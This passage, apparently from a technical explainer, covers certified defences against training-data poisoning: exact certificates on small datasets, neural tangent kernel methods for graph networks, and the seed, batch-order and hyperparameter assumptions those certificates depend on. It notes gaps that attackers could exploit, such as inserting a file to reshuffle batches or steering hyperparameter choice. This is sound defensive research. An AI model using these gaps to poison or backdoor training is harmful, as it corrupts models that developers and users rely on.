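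- On a diabetes dataset with 320 points, the attacker could change 50 numerical labels by up to 0.5. The optimal attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling.

The existing incomplete methods certified 0% test accuracy in all these settings. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the datasets being smaller than those in earlier work. One bad example has 500 times as much influence on the average gradient in a batch of 20 as in a batch of 10,000. Incomplete methods therefore need large datasets to give useful results, but the exact method can handle only small ones.

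### Infinitely wide networks

Another way to make the problem manageable is to study a network whose training is easier to describe. The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly training on one input affects the output on another:

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's numerical output before it chooses a label. With squared loss, a small gradient step on the example $(x',y')$ changes the output on $x$ by about $-\alpha\,K(x,x')\,(f_\theta(x')-y')$. In an ordinary network, $K$ changes as the parameters change. As the layers become wider, $K$ changes less, and in the limit of infinite width it stays fixed throughout training.

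The effect of training then depends on the labels and a fixed table of similarities between inputs, so the developer no longer has to track millions of parameters. The nested problem of choosing poison and then training becomes a single mixed-integer linear program. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses this program to determine exactly whether flipped labels can change a prediction. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar program to certify predictions against changes to the input features, including backdoors.

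Real networks have finite width, so their predictions can differ from those of an infinitely wide network. Without a bound on that difference, a certificate that is exact for the infinitely wide network could be false for the real one. This is why Mohgaonkar and colleagues switched to parameter boxes for networks of ordinary width.

Both kernel papers apply their methods to graph neural networks, which classify linked items. Gosch and colleagues' 2026 certificates for poisoned labels and links use voting instead of the kernel, so they apply to ordinary networks of any design.

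The method assigns each link to a shard by hashing the features of the two items it connects. Changes to labels and links share one budget, so a radius of 12 covers, for example, seven flipped labels and five deleted links.

When the Cora-ML dataset is split into more than 50 shards, each shard has almost no links. A network trained on one of these shards behaves like a network that ignores links, which would be immune to link poisoning anyway. Gosch and colleagues generate links within each shard to prevent this.

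### A certificate for one random seed

Abstract Gradient Training, *FullCert*, *MIBP-Cert* and the exact method all assume that training starts from the same parameters and processes the examples in the same order, with or without an attack. In practice, a random seed usually determines both. The guarantees hold even if the attacker knows the seed.

A developer who retrains with a new seed needs new certificates. In the one-parameter example, starting at 4 instead of 0 gives a box from 2.1875 to 2.8125 after two steps, which doesn't overlap the original box. The developer could start with an interval that includes both values, but the box would then be wider from the beginning. Sosnin and colleagues say that these assumptions can be relaxed, but that doing so takes more computation and weakens the guarantees.

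Fixing the order also matters when the developer removes suspicious data and retrains. The deletion certificate applies only if the remaining examples stay in their original batches. If the training program fills the gaps by moving later examples forward, many batches change. An attacker can cause the same problem by inserting a file.

The learning rate, batch size and number of steps must also be independent of the poison. Developers often try several settings and keep the one that performs best on held-out data. If the attacker can influence which setting they keep, a certificate for the training run with that setting does not cover this influence. Developers can avoid this by fixing the settings and the seed in advance, or by choosing them with trusted data and a procedure that does not depend on the suspect training set.
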